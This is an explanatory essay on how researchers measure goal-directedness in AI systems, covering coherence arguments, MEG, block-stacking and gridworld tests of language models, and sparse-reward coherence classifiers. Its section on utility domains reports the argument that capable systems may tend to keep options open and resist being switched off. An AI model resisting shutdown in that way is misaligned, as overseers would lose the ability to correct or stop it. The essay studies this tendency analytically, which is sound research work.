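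The choice of state matters even for rewards that may depend on actions. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) consider the task of always moving in the same direction on a grid, whether left, right, up or down. If the state is only the position, no reward makes the four policies that do this better than all others, because any reward that makes both "always left" and "always up" optimal also makes it optimal to go left in some cells and up in others. If the state also includes the last move, a reward for repeating that move expresses the task.

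If the state contains the whole history, no two states can lead to the same next state. The comparisons are then independent of one another, so every deterministic policy passes, including those with a memory. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) starts with a utility for every finite history and defines the reward for a step as the change in utility when that step is added to the history so far. Obtaining a reward that depends only on the latest step requires a further axiom, that putting the same step in front of two histories scales the strength of the preference between them by a factor that depends only on that step. The usual conditions for rational preference therefore give no reason by themselves to expect a reward on the latest step, let alone one on the cells.

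### How the domain of a utility function changes the conclusion

Specifying the domain of the utility function changes the dispute over coherence arguments. A simple theorem shows that in deterministic worlds where only the state at some final time has value, some policies are optimal only if all final states are equally valuable. No preference for some final states over others can therefore explain these policies.

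The policy that never moves is optimal only if all three final values are equal. On the last step, it stays in L when it could move to M, and stays in M when it could move to L, so L and M must have equal value. The same reasoning applies to M and R. If runs last at least two steps, the theorem excludes three of the 12 policies, the same three that were optimal only for a constant reward. The other nine, including the shuttle, are optimal for some final values that are not all equal.

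Coherence therefore constrains behaviour when utilities concern final states, but not when the observer may also add rewards for individual actions along the way. Shah's objection is correct in the second case and the defenders' reply in the first, but neither settles which case suits an AI system.

The domain also affects predictions about what most goals have in common. Turner and colleagues prove that in many environments where a system can be shut down, most state-based rewards make it optimal to keep a range of options open. Some people in AI safety take such results as a reason to expect capable systems to resist being switched off.

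The strength of the tendency depends on what the utilities are about. Suppose a system first chooses "off" or "on", then presses one of two buttons at each of ten steps. The buttons turn a screen red or green after "on", but after "off" they do nothing and the screen stays blank. Each outcome gets a utility drawn independently from the same continuous distribution.

- If an outcome is the last screen, there are three outcomes, blank, red and green, and "off" is best with probability 1/3.
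- If an outcome is the whole sequence of screens, "off" leads to one sequence and "on" to 2¹⁰ = 1,024, so "off" is best with probability 1/1,025.
- If an outcome also includes the buttons that the system pressed, 1,024 outcomes follow each choice, and "off" is best half the time.

The tendency to stay on disappears in the last case, even though the environment and the system's abilities are the same in every case. When utilities can depend on each button press, a typical goal rewards an arbitrary sequence of presses, and the best policy for it looks like random twitching.

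### Worlds that keep records

Real environments are more like the enlarged worlds than the three bare cells. A robot that crosses a room drains its battery, wears down its wheels and adds to a log of its commands. An AI agent built on a language model usually works from text that includes its earlier actions, so its state contains much of its history. A reward on such states can encode a policy almost as easily as a reward on actions can.

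*Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019) makes this point with the example of a traveller who pays $50 to go from San Francisco to San Jose, another $50 to go on to Berkeley, and another $50 to return to San Francisco. If the states are the three cities, the trip seems to prove that the traveller's preferences are inconsistent. But the traveller comes home older and with new memories, so the trip ends in a different state from the one in which it began. Since no state ever recurs exactly, no series of real choices can prove that preferences between states are inconsistent. The essay's author later lost confidence in its two formal definitions of coherence but stood by the broad argument, which does not depend on them.

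The essay also considers an extreme case in which the laws of physics are reversible. The whole past could then be worked out from the exact present state of the universe, so a preference about states could encode any preference about history. The essay sets this case aside because expectations about advanced AI should not depend on such low-level features of physics. That is reasonable, but memories, logs and transcripts also record the past, and they are not low-level features. An AI system may well act on them.

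A state-based reward therefore excludes contrived goals only if the state leaves out the records. In a gridworld, the researcher leaves them out when designing the grid, often without noticing that this is a choice. Outside gridworlds, the researcher has to decide deliberately which features of the world a goal may concern.

### Goals about conduct

Leaving the records out has a drawback, because some real goals concern the past or how something happens. The 2019 essay gives the example of an author who wants at least one person to read a certain book every year for a thousand years. In any given year, the world may hold no trace of whether anyone read it the year before, so no single state shows whether the author has succeeded. A musician who wants to play a whole song is not satisfied by playing the last note with a false memory of the rest. People who think they should keep promises or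 never lie also care about what they do, not only about the state of the world afterwards. A measure that uses only states without records would score such people too low or credit them with goals they don't have.

Rewards on states alone may not explain some of the behaviour that safety researchers want from AI. *Consequentialism & corrigibility* distinguishes preferences about the state of the world after a course of action from preferences about what happens during it. It argues that corrigibility, a system's willingness to let people correct it or shut it down, fits badly with preferences about future states alone. It also says there are very good reasons to expect powerful future systems to have preferences about the distant future. If so, rewards on states are a reasonable first guess at the goals that worry people most, but failing to find one that explains a system's behaviour is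 weak evidence that the system has no goal.

Even the shuttle can be purposeful. If L and M are rooms that gather dust whenever the robot is elsewhere, and its job is to keep both clean, then moving back and forth between them is an excellent policy. An observer who uses only the three cells as states will find no strict preference that explains the shuttle, but one who adds the amount of dust in each room can explain it with a reward for clean floors. Dust seems more natural to add than a record of the last move, but the ranking test gives no reason to prefer it, since either addition yields a reward that fits the shuttle.

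## What changes when the outcome variables are fixed in advance?

An observer who defines the state after watching the shuttling robot can always include something, such as dust or a record of the last move, that makes the behaviour optimal. To guard against this, the observer can list the *target variables* in advance, which are the only features of the world that a candidate utility function may depend on. MacDermott and colleagues build their measure, *maximum entropy goal-directedness* (MEG), around such a list.

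### A causal model of the mouse

MEG starts from a diagram of causes. In the mouse and cheese example, it has three variables: the side the cheese is on, the mouse's move, and whether the mouse gets the cheese. The cheese is equally likely to be on the left or the right. An arrow runs from the cheese's side to the move because the mouse sees the cheese before it moves. Arrows also run from the cheese's side and from the move to the outcome. The diagram and the probability of each variable given its direct causes together form a *causal Bayesian network*. The observer can use this network to calculate how often the mouse would get the cheese if it moved differently.

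The observer then labels the mouse's move as the *decision variable* and getting the cheese as the target variable. The hypothesis is that the mouse moves to raise some utility that depends only on the target. The observer adds this utility to the diagram without having found it inside the mouse, so including it is justified only if it improves predictions, as Dennett required.

Longer tasks fit the same scheme, since an MDP is a network with a state, a decision and a utility at each step. The observer can compute MEG in an MDP without drawing the diagram, but must be able to run other policies in the environment, because records of what the system did are not enough.

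### The most random pursuer

A mouse's goal alone does not determine how often the mouse will go wrong. MEG therefore covers every possible level of success and, for each one, uses the most random policy that succeeds that often. The measure of randomness is *entropy*, which is highest when all actions are equally likely and zero when the action is certain. A less random policy would assume something about the mouse beyond its goal and how often it succeeds.

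Suppose the utility is +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it, and the mouse goes to the cheese with probability 0.8. Its expected utility is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. A mouse that succeeded 90% of the time on the left and 70% on the right would have the same expected utility, but its moves would be slightly less random on average. The most random policy with this expected utility succeeds 80% of the time on each side.

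In a single decision like this one, the most random policies all choose each action with probability proportional to exp(β × expected utility of the action), where β is a *rationality parameter*. At β = 0 the mouse moves at random, and as β grows it comes closer to always taking the best action. Here β = ln 2 gives odds of 4 to 1 in favour of the cheese.

The score is the average log probability that the best-fitting policy of this kind gives to the mouse's actual moves, minus the log probability under uniformly random action:

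- The prediction of 80% earns 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50.
- A prediction of 50% for each side earns ln 0.5 = −0.69.
- The difference, and so the mouse's score, is 0.19.

A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0 − (−0.69) = 0.69, because the best-fitting policy predicts every move with certainty. The unit is the *nat*, a measure of evidence in natural logarithms. A score of 0.69 means each move is twice as probable under the goal hypothesis as under random action, and a score of 0.19 means it is about 1.2 times as probable on average. Evidence adds up over repeated trials, so ten trials with the 80% mouse would give about 1.9 nats in favour of the goal, making the observed moves nearly 7 times as probable under the goal hypothesis as under random action.

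When there are several moves, this pursuer makes different mistakes from one with a fixed error rate. Suppose the cheese is two cells away and the mouse has exactly two moves, each towards the cheese or away from it. Of the four possible pairs of moves, only moving towards the cheese twice succeeds. The most random mouse that succeeds three times in four chooses that pair with probability 3/4 and each of the others with probability 1/12. It therefore moves towards the cheese first with probability 5/6. If it does, it moves towards the cheese again with probability 9/10. If its first move is wrong, it is equally likely to move either way, since the cheese is already out of reach. This mouse scores 0.55 out of a possible 1.39.

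A different mouse that also succeeds three times in four, but fails only by running away twice, scores 0.55 as well. In an MDP with one given utility function, MEG depends on a policy only through its expected utility. Under the best-fitting policy, the log probability of each action is β times the difference between the action's value and the value of the state in which the system takes it. Over a whole run, these log probabilities add up on average to β times the expected utility, minus a constant that is the same for every policy. Everitt and colleagues therefore have reason to list MEG among the measures that equate goal-directedness with performance.

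Multiplying a utility function by a nonzero constant, or adding a constant to it, doesn't change the score, because the most random policies stay the same. If the observer instead fixed β at 1, doubling the utilities would raise the log probability of a perfect mouse's moves from −0.13 to −0.018, and the mouse would seem more goal-directed even though its moves were the same.

The constant may also be negative, so a mouse that always runs from the cheese scores 0.69 too. Its consistent failure is no more likely to be an accident than consistent success would be. MacDermott and colleagues point out that the two cases can be distinguished by putting a minus sign on the scores of policies that do worse than random action.

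### From one utility function to a list of targets

MEG comes in three versions, which differ in how much the observer has to know:

- For a known utility function, the score is the one just calculated.
- For a class of utility functions, it is the highest score that any member of the class achieves.
- For a list of target variables, the class contains every utility function of those variables.

The last version is useful when an observer suspects that a system is trying to influence something but doesn't know in which direction. MacDermott and colleagues give the example of a content recommender that may be trying to change its users' preferences. The observer can make those preferences the target without guessing which ones the recommender is trying to produce.

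In the mouse example, if the only target is whether the mouse gets the cheese, there are in effect three utility functions to try: one that favours getting the cheese, one that favours missing it, and one that is indifferent. The mouse has four possible deterministic policies, and their scores depend on the choice of targets as follows.

| Policy | Target: getting the cheese | Target: the mouse's move | Targets: the cheese's side and the mouse's move |
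|---|---|---|---|
| Goes to the cheese | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Runs from the cheese | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Always goes left | 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Always goes right | 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

A mouse that always goes left scores zero when the target is the cheese. It gets the cheese half the time, as a random mouse would, so no utility function over the cheese helps predict its behavior. Without a fixed target, the mouse would count as goal-directed, because a reward that copied its policy would fit its behavior perfectly.

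When both the cheese's side and the move are targets, the safeguard no longer works. For each policy, a utility function can give 1 to whichever move the policy makes on each side, which is a policy-copying reward, so all four policies get the maximum. MacDermott and colleagues state the general result that every deterministic policy has maximal goal-directedness with respect to its own actions if the class of utility functions is rich enough. The middle column shows why the class has to be rich. A utility that depends only on the move cannot favour left when the cheese is on the left and right when it is on the right, so it does not fit a mouse that follows the cheese.

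MacDermott and colleagues recommend leaving the system's actions out of the target variables to avoid utility functions that overfit a policy. They add that an observer would learn little from measuring a language model's goal-directedness with respect to the text it produces, since that text is its action.

Some goals, however, involve something the system observes. For example, a robot may be told which of two boxes to go to. If the only target is the box it reaches, an obedient robot looks as aimless as the mouse in the middle column, because it goes to each box half the time. MacDermott and colleagues note that the instruction has to be a target too. But then every fixed response to the instruction gets the maximum score in this small world, so the observer can't credit obedience without also crediting a robot that always disobeys or one that ignores the instruction and always goes left.

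### Goals that the system cannot affect

Under MEG, a constant reward gives every policy a score of zero, because it predicts behaviour no better than assuming random action does. MacDermott and colleagues prove that the same holds for any utility the system cannot influence, meaning that no arrows lead from the decision to the variables on which the utility depends. A thermostat, for example, scores zero for the goal of making the sun rise. Adding variables the system cannot influence to the list of targets does not raise its score unless the list also contains something it can change.

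The score cannot exceed the sum of ln(number of available actions) over all decisions. A policy reaches this limit if it is strictly optimal for the utility function, or strictly worst. A policy that ties for best scores less, because a random policy had a better chance of doing equally well. The limit grows with the number of decisions, so a score of 2 would be impossible for the mouse with one move and low for a system that makes a hundred. Comparing raw scores between environments of different sizes therefore makes little sense.

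The restriction on the targets has to exclude contrived goals, because the upper limit does not. Every deterministic policy would reach that limit if a reward for acting exactly as that policy does were available.

### Intermediate variables

An observer may not know a system's final goal, or may not be able to wait for it. A theorem on what MacDermott and colleagues call *pseudo-terminal goals* gives a condition under which earlier variables can be used instead. If the decision gives no further information about the final target once the intermediate variables are known, then the score for the intermediate variables is at least as high as that for the target.

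The proof converts any utility function over the later variables into one over the intermediate variables, by assigning each of their values the average utility that follows from it. Because of the screening off, that average does not depend on the policy, so every policy has the same expected utility under both functions. The two functions therefore lead to the same predictions and the same score. The score for the intermediate variables is the highest over all their utility functions, so it cannot be lower than the score for the later variables. This means that a system directed at the state of the world next week must also appear directed at tomorrow's state, provided that its present decisions affect next week's state only through tomorrow's.

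The screening-off condition matters because a variable that comes between a decision and an outcome can still score lower than the outcome. The mouse's final position comes between its move and whether it gets the cheese, but it does not screen off the move from the outcome, because the side the cheese is on affects both. A mouse that follows the cheese scores 0.69 with the cheese as target but 0 with its position as target, because it goes to different places on different occasions and its position alone looks random.

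The theorem implies that the score never falls as the targets move closer to the system and become more detailed. This helps an observer who is worried about missing a goal, but it can also raise the score for purposeless habits. Suppose the mouse can go to any of four cells, two of which always hold cheese, and it always goes to the same one of these two. If the target is the cheese, the best prediction divides the probability equally between the two cells that hold it, and the score is ln 4 − ln 2 = 0.69. If the target is the mouse's cell, a utility for that one cell predicts the mouse perfectly, and the score is ln 4 = 1.39. A mouse that always went to one of the empty cells would also score 1.39 with this target.

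### How targets can reveal actions

Leaving the actions off the list is not enough if they can be inferred from the variables on it. In the row of three cells, each available action leads to a different cell, so any two successive positions determine the move between them. Suppose the targets are the system's positions at every step. The definition allows any utility function of the targets taken together, including one that adds 1 for each pair of successive positions that the shuttle, (right, left, left), would produce. The shuttle is strictly optimal for this function and gets the maximum score.

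MacDermott and colleagues avoid this in their experiments by giving each state a single reward value that doesn't depend on what came before it. With state-based rewards like these, no reward makes the shuttle strictly optimal. The list of targets and the form of the utility function are therefore separate restrictions, and an observer has to fix both in advance. When moves are partly random, an observer can infer the actions less exactly from the positions, but a utility over whole sequences of positions can still favour many arbitrary routines.

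A score may be misleadingly low if the system pursues something the observer did not measure. MacDermott and colleagues also warn that the score may change when the observer divides the targets or decisions more finely. They conclude that MEG measures the evidence that a chosen set of variables provides, and that a system may have goals even when this evidence is lacking. Rajcic and Søgaard find conceptual and technical problems in MEG's definition itself.

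Even with suitable targets, MEG reflects only the situations a system encounters. Two policies that differ only in the starting state can have scores that differ by any amount, if one turns left into a region where it behaves purposefully and the other turns right into a region where it wanders. A utility function may also predict behaviour well only because it happened to correlate with the real goal during the test. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that changing the environment and observing the response might distinguish the two, but leave this to later work.

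### Tests in CliffWorld

MacDermott and colleagues tried MEG in CliffWorld, a 4-by-10 grid. The agent starts in the top left corner and tries to reach the top right corner, with a cliff along the top row between them. At each step, wind has a 30% chance of carrying the agent one square further up than its chosen move would. The reward is +10 in the goal square, −10 on the cliff and −1 elsewhere.

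The researchers computed two scores for each policy. The known-utility score uses the environment's own reward. For the unknown-utility score, they trained a small neural network to assign a number to each state so that the numbers predicted the policy as well as possible. In one experiment, the policies were optimal and the goal region varied from one square to four. In the other, the agent took the best action except on a fixed share of steps, when it moved at random. The scores, in nats, were as follows.

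| Policy | Known utility | Unknown utility |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal, goal of 1 square | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| Optimal, goal of 2 squares | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| Optimal, goal of 3 squares | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| Optimal, goal of 4 squares | 18.9 | 35.4 |
| Random on 10% of steps | 2.4 | 26.1 |
| Random on 30% of steps | 0.95 | 11.0 |
| Random on 50% of steps | 0.20 | 2.9 |
| Random on 70% of steps | 0.003 | 0.10 |
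| Random on 90% of steps | 0.008 | 0.091 |

As the share of random steps grows, both scores fall almost to zero. This is the most reassuring result for the safeguard, because the neural network could have assigned any pattern of numbers to the 40 squares, yet it detected almost no goal-directedness in mostly random behaviour. However, the test didn't include any policies that were regular but purposeless, which are the ones where contrived rewards cause trouble.

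The known-utility score is already very low when only 10% of steps are random, probably because random steps beside the cliff lose a lot of reward. The agent is as likely to take a random step there as anywhere else, so its average reward is low. The most random policy with the same average reward is much more erratic than the agent, so it predicts the agent's actions badly.

The unknown-utility score for the same agent is 26.1, so some other reward on states predicts its behaviour better by almost 24 nats, a factor of about 20 billion per run. But the researchers built this agent to pursue the environment's reward, with occasional slips. So even when the list of targets is sensible, the best-scoring utility function may not be the one that produced the behaviour.

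Similarly, the known-utility score for optimal policies falls as the goal is enlarged and the task gets easier, from 37.8 for one square to 16.8 for three, with a slight rise at four. When many policies do well, doing well is weaker evidence that a system is pursuing the goal. The unknown-utility score hardly changes. MacDermott and colleagues explain this by plotting where the agent spends its time, which shows that the optimal policy heads for the nearest goal squares even when there are four. A reward for those squares alone predicts this behaviour better than a reward for all four, because fewer policies do well on it. For the same reason, the mouse that always went to the same one of two cells with cheese scored higher when the cell was the target.

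The unknown-utility score tends to favour the narrowest goal that fits the agent's behaviour. If the nearest squares were blocked, an agent with the broad goal would go to the others, while an agent with the narrow goal would not. The score from the original grid does not distinguish between these agents. A high score is therefore good evidence that the agent's route is not an accident, but weaker evidence about what the agent wants.

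The search for a utility function can also fail to find the best one. When the goal is a single square, the unknown-utility score is 34.3, below the known-utility score of 37.8. The true maximum over all rewards on states is at least the score of any one of them, so the search must have missed it. MacDermott and colleagues warn that their method guarantees only a lower bound when a neural network represents the utility function, and they expect the computation to be difficult in large environments.

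### A single goal stated beforehand

The strictest way to prevent overfitting is to allow only one candidate goal and specify it before looking at the behaviour. Everitt and colleagues do this with language models by taking the goal from the prompt, so they don't search through possible goals and risk finding a contrived one that fits the behaviour. Their score compares what a model achieves with what its abilities would allow.

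The models stacked simulated blocks between 5 and 10 cm high. They could measure a block as often as they liked, but each reading had a random error with a standard deviation of 10% of the block's height. There were four tasks:

- In the first, the model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, which required good measurements.
- In the second, it knew the heights and had to divide the blocks into two towers as equal as possible.
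- In the third, it also had to build those towers, while 20% of its actions turned into random ones and irrelevant Wikipedia text sometimes interrupted it.
- The last task combined all these demands.

To estimate what a model could have achieved on the first task, the researchers recorded its errors when it only had to measure a block. They then ran 10,000 simulations, each time adding errors of this size to the true heights, choosing the two blocks that seemed tallest, and noting the real height of the resulting tower. With five blocks, two blocks picked at random have an average total height of 15 cm, and the two tallest have 17.5 cm. If a model's measuring ability would allow 17.4 cm and it achieves 16.8 cm, its score is (16.8 − 15)/(17.4 − 15) = 0.75.

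Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, using three, four and five blocks with 30 runs in each setting. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to using their full abilities, even on the third task, which no model performed perfectly, so the score separates effort from success. *GDM paper*, a short commentary on the study, puts these two models above 95% and GPT-4 above 70%, and objects that a measure on which models already score so close to the maximum cannot show whether later models are more goal-directed.

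The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks. Telling a model to "really go for it" improved its results, and telling it that its answer did not matter made them worse, but encouragement did not close the gap. Forgetfulness in long conversations does not fully explain the gap. Gemini models generally did better when the researchers led them through the same steps one at a time in a single conversation than when they had to organise the whole task themselves.

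A low score still has more than one explanation. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that developers may also have trained a model to keep its answers short or to finish quickly, which would give it a reason to stop measuring early. Such a model would score low on block stacking even though it had a goal, because it was pursuing something else.

Arghal and colleagues also state the goal in advance, but in a gridworld. They asked GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight language model from OpenAI, to move to a marked square, and compared its moves with those on a shortest route. The grids ranged from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares, with six wall densities. They used ten grids for each combination of size and density and ran the model ten times on each grid. They let the model see the whole grid because it often retraced its steps needlessly in trials with hidden squares, which would have made it hard to tell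 whether it failed from poor ability or because it lacked the goal.

The share of optimal moves fell from 97.3% on the smallest grids to 78.7% on the largest, and from 100% on open grids to 66.6% in the densest mazes. Rotating, reflecting or transposing the grids, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference. A reward that copied the model's moves on the original grid would have given no prediction for a rotated one, so this result supports the stated goal in a way that accuracy on a single grid could not.

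Arghal and colleagues also tested whether the model was pursuing the goal with a wrong map. They trained a second, much smaller network to read the contents of each square from the model's internal activity. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid were optimal on the resulting map. The researchers trained this second network on the true contents of the grids, not on the model's moves, which matters because an observer who chooses beliefs to fit behaviour can explain any behaviour. The 57.9% figure is still only moderate evidence, because two of the four directions often lead towards a goal, so some mistakes would match a wrong map by chance.

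Another set of experiments in the study shows that a measure that names only one goal can miss a model's tendency to pursue something else. On some grids, the model had to pick up a key to open a door on the way to the goal, and it succeeded every time. The researchers then removed the door, which left the key useless. The model reached the goal in 98.9% of these runs, but in 17% it picked up the key anyway, and 75% of its non-optimal moves took it closer to the key. On grids with two equally short routes, one of them past a useless key, it picked up the key 67.3% of the time. Arghal and colleagues suspect the model had learned from its training data to associate keys with progress in games.

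A test that recorded only whether the model reached the marked square would have shown almost nothing wrong on the grids without a door. Arghal and colleagues noticed the model's attraction to the key because they had placed the key on those grids and counted the moves towards it, which made it a second candidate goal. If the model had been drawn to an object they weren't tracking, its moves towards that object would have looked like ordinary error.

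## Do sparse rewards exclude the contrived ones?

A measure that searches for goals nobody named in advance needs many candidates, so it has to give the contrived ones less weight. One proposal is to favour sparse rewards. A reward for being in R is nonzero in one of three cells, whereas a reward that copies the policy needs a nonzero entry for every cell where the system acts.

### Wide margins and small rewards

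In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell dealt with the surplus of fitting rewards by choosing the one that best separates the observed policy from its rivals. Zhu, Zhang and Boedecker (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization*, restate the method exactly. The candidates are state-based rewards that make the policy optimal and whose size in any state is at most some limit. Among these, the observer picks the reward with the highest value of

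Σ [V(next state under the policy) − V(best alternative next state)] − λ Σ |r(s)|,

where both sums run over all states and V is the value of a state under the observed policy. The first sum is the margin by which the policy's actions beat the next-best ones. It is zero for a constant reward, so the method has no reason to choose one. The second sum penalises large rewards, and because it adds up absolute values, it tends to push the less useful ones to exactly zero.

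For the policy (right, right, stay) with γ = 0.9, the total margin works out as 2.9r(R) − 1.9r(M) − r(L). Suppose no reward may exceed 1 in size. The answer then depends on λ:

- Below 1, the best reward is 1 in R and −1 in both other cells.
- Between 1 and 1.9, it is 1 in R, −1 in M and 0 in L.
- Between 1.9 and 2.9, it is 1 in R and 0 elsewhere.
- Above 2.9, it is 0 everywhere.

Zhu and colleagues prove that a cutoff like 2.9 always exists, and they set λ just below it to look for the simplest reward. In a test on a 16-by-16 gridworld, the optimal policy for the reward they recovered matched the original policy in 94% of the squares.

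The method also finds a sparse reward for the shuttle, (right, left, left). With λ between 0.5 and 1, it returns −1 in R and 0 elsewhere, which has one nonzero entry, like the reward for being in R. But the whole margin comes from the shuttle's choice in R, and the margin is zero in L and M because the shuttle only ties for best there. An observer who looked at the reward without checking the margin in each cell would think the method had found a simple goal.

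Ng and Russell were trying to identify a system's goal rather than decide whether it has one, so this is not a failure on their part. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* (2018) describes both the margin and the penalty as heuristics, and reports that Ng and Russell thought there might be other useful ones.

### Counting rewards instead of choosing one

Xu and Rivera don't select a single best reward. They ask how often a policy would turn up if somebody drew rewards at random and built an optimal system for each. They compare three ways of drawing a policy:

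- *Uniform policy sampling* picks an action at random in each state, so all policies are equally likely.
- *Uniform reward sampling* draws a number between −1 and 1 for every transition, then takes an optimal policy for that reward.
- *Uniform sparsity sampling* does the same for a random subset of the transitions and gives the rest a reward of zero or nearly zero.

The score is a policy's probability under one sampling procedure divided by its probability under a less demanding one. In the three-cell world, uniform policy sampling gives each policy a probability of 1/12. For a very patient system (γ close to 1), uniform reward sampling gives (right, right, stay) a probability of 5/21, so its score is (5/21)/(1/12), or about 2.9. Xu and Rivera also describe a version that samples near-optimal policies, since real systems are rarely optimal.

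An exact calculation is impractical in larger worlds. Ten states with four actions each already give 4¹⁰, or about a million, policies. Xu and Rivera therefore generate equal numbers of policies by both procedures and train a classifier to estimate the probability p that a given policy came from the more demanding one. By Bayes' rule, the score is p/(1 − p). For (right, right, stay), a perfect classifier would output 20/27, which gives a score of 20/7, or about 2.9, as before.

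The rewards apply to transitions and may depend on the action, so every policy-copying reward is still a candidate. The measure limits the harm by counting how many rewards favour each policy. Each of the 12 policies has a copying reward and the same number of similar rewards that also favour it, so copying rewards give no policy an advantage over another.

The clearest case is γ = 0, where a system cares only about its next reward and so takes the action with the highest reward in each cell. With random rewards, every action in a cell is equally likely to have the highest reward, so each policy has probability 1/2 × 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/12 and a score of 1. Sparse random rewards give the same result if ties are broken at random. Scores can differ from 1 only when a system looks ahead and its actions lead to different places. I think this is a better answer to the copying reward than a ban, because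 it follows from how the score works and nobody has to decide which rewards look contrived.

Xu and Rivera argue separately that short-sighted policies will score low, because many other policies take the same action in a given state and do equally well there. The argument is loose, since random rewards almost never leave two complete policies tied for best. The calculation for γ = 0 supports the weaker claim that short-sighted systems score 1 on average, whatever γ the observer assumes, because a system that maximises only its next random reward is equally likely to follow any policy. A particular short-sighted system can still score 2.9 if it happens to act as a patient one would.

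### Sparsity and the shuttle

Requiring sparse rewards should favour natural goals further, and when rewards depend only on states, it does exclude a few more policies. With one nonzero reward, only three of the 12 policies can be strictly optimal, those that go to one cell and stay there. With two nonzero rewards, each of the five policies that pass the ranking test can be strictly optimal. For example, (stay, right, stay) is strictly optimal when the reward is 0.1 in R, −1 in M and 0 in L.

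Rewards on transitions give a different result. Suppose the only reward is 1 for moving right from L. To collect it again, the system must return to L, so its best policy is to shuttle between L and M. A reward for moving left from M has the same effect. Shuttling therefore needs only one nonzero reward, the same number as going to R and staying there.

The table gives the scores in the three-cell world when all rewards are random and when only one is nonzero. Both cases use γ close to 1 and a random choice among tied policies.

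| Policies (score of each) | Transitions, all random | Transitions, one nonzero | States, all random | States, one nonzero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go to M and stay | 2.9 | 1.4 | 4 | 3 |
| Go to one end and stay (two policies) | 2.9 | 1.4 | 4 | 2.5 |
| Shuttle between M and one end (two policies) | 1.7 | 2.2 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Stay at both ends, leave M (two policies) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Stay in M and one end, leave the other (two policies) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
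| The remaining three | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

Sparsity raises the shuttle's score in both settings. With rewards on transitions, the shuttle even overtakes the policies that go to a cell and stay. When every transition has a random reward, staying put has an advantage because shuttling collects the average of two rewards, which is less likely to be very high than a single reward. That advantage disappears when only one transition has a reward. A reward on either of two of the seven transitions then leads to a given shuttle, while a reward on only one leads to a given resting place.

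Sparse rewards also create ties between policies. If the only nonzero reward is −1 in R, the system only has to avoid R, and shuttling between L and M is as good as any other way of doing that. With random rewards in all three cells, such ties almost never happen, and the shuttle scores 0. In one experiment, Xu and Rivera gave the unrewarded states tiny random rewards instead of zeros to avoid having many policies perform about equally well.

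A three-cell world exaggerates these effects, but it shows that sparsity doesn't reliably lower the scores of policies that look aimless. It is also unclear how sparse the rewards should be. In an earlier account of the work, *Measuring coherence of policies in toy environments* (2024), Xu, Ngo and Soto draw the number of rewarded transitions uniformly between 1 and the total, so on average about half the transitions have a reward. They considered favouring smaller numbers but were unsure which choice would be most principled. They noted that with a single rewarded transition, many policies would score 0 because no such reward makes them optimal.

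### Random worlds with ten states

Xu and Rivera tested the measure on 10,000 randomly generated worlds with ten states, four actions and γ = 0.9. Every action was deterministic, and every state had an action that left the system where it was. They computed optimal policies for half the worlds, drew random policies for the other half, and trained classifiers to tell the optimal policies from the random ones.

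Policies were more likely to be optimal for some sampled reward if they stayed put less often and had more states within one step of those they visited. How often a policy stayed put was the most useful clue, followed by the number of states within one step, and then the distance to the loop in which the policy ended up. Combining the clues improved accuracy by only 1 to 4 percentage points, and a small neural network did little better than logistic regression, a much simpler method.

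Xu and Rivera connect these clues with power-seeking, since Turner and colleagues had found that optimal policies tend to keep options open, but the main result has a simpler explanation. If one action in four leaves the system where it is, a random policy stays put in 2.5 of the ten states on average. A patient system that maximises a reward usually does best by reaching one good state and staying there, so it should rarely stop anywhere else. Counting the states where a system stops is a fair way to spot a random policy, but a system that went round an arbitrary loop without stopping would also look goal-directed by this test.

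These results compare optimal policies with random ones, so they provide little evidence about the effect of sparsity. To test that effect, Xu and Rivera tried to distinguish policies for sparse rewards from policies for rewards on every transition, but their classifiers failed. Xu, Ngo and Soto report that the two procedures gave approximately equal results in these small worlds. This is not very surprising, since about half the transitions were rewarded in the sparse version.

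The measure also had trouble in worlds where each action led to a random mixture of states. The researchers drew 10,000 rewards and found that no optimal policy came up more than three times, whether or not the rewards were sparse. This may be because the actions had such similar consequences that the immediate rewards determined which one was best, much as they do when γ = 0. But the test was weak, because with a million possible policies, one with a score of 100 would come up only about once in 10,000 draws.

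### A taxi and a language model

Xu and Rivera ran a larger test using Taxi, a standard simulated task with 500 states, in which a taxi picks up a passenger and drives to a destination. They trained 50 systems on random rewards in every state and 50 on random rewards in about 1% of the states. This time a classifier could tell the two groups apart.

The classifiers did less well on systems trained for the actual task. The normal Taxi reward is +20 for a correct delivery, −10 for an illegal pickup or drop-off, and −1 for any other step. Delivering a passenger is a clear goal, but the classifiers grouped these systems with the ones that had random rewards everywhere. Xu and Rivera suspect this is because a taxi can collect the delivery reward only once, whereas the systems trained on sparse random rewards could return to a rewarded state repeatedly.

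In another test, Xu and Rivera changed 70 to 80 of the trained taxi's actions so that it got stuck in loops. The classifiers gave the damaged policies roughly the same ratings as the originals. Xu and Rivera call the Taxi results inconclusive and warn that nobody has a reliable set of goal-directed and aimless policies for checking such a measure. I count the result for the damaged policies as evidence against these classifiers, since a measure of goal-directedness should detect when a system stops reaching its goal.

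Their last experiment used LLaMA-2-7B, Meta's 2023 open-weight language model. The researchers trained copies of it further on school mathematics problems. They corrected some copies on every token, or piece of a word, and others on only one or ten randomly chosen tokens. They then applied a classifier to the models' *activations*, the numbers inside the network as it processes text. On models trained with a second set of problems, the classifier correctly ranked the single-token models as the most sparsely trained, followed by the ten-token models and then the fully corrected ones. Its accuracy for the fully corrected models was above 70%.

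This shows that the amount of feedback in training changes the model internally in a way that a classifier can recognise on new data, but not that the change amounts to a goal. A model corrected on one token is still learning to imitate text, only with less guidance, and nobody tested whether the sparsely trained copies pursued anything more persistently. The experiment was also small for 2024, and the models weren't doing the kind of long tasks that developers now train AI agents to do.

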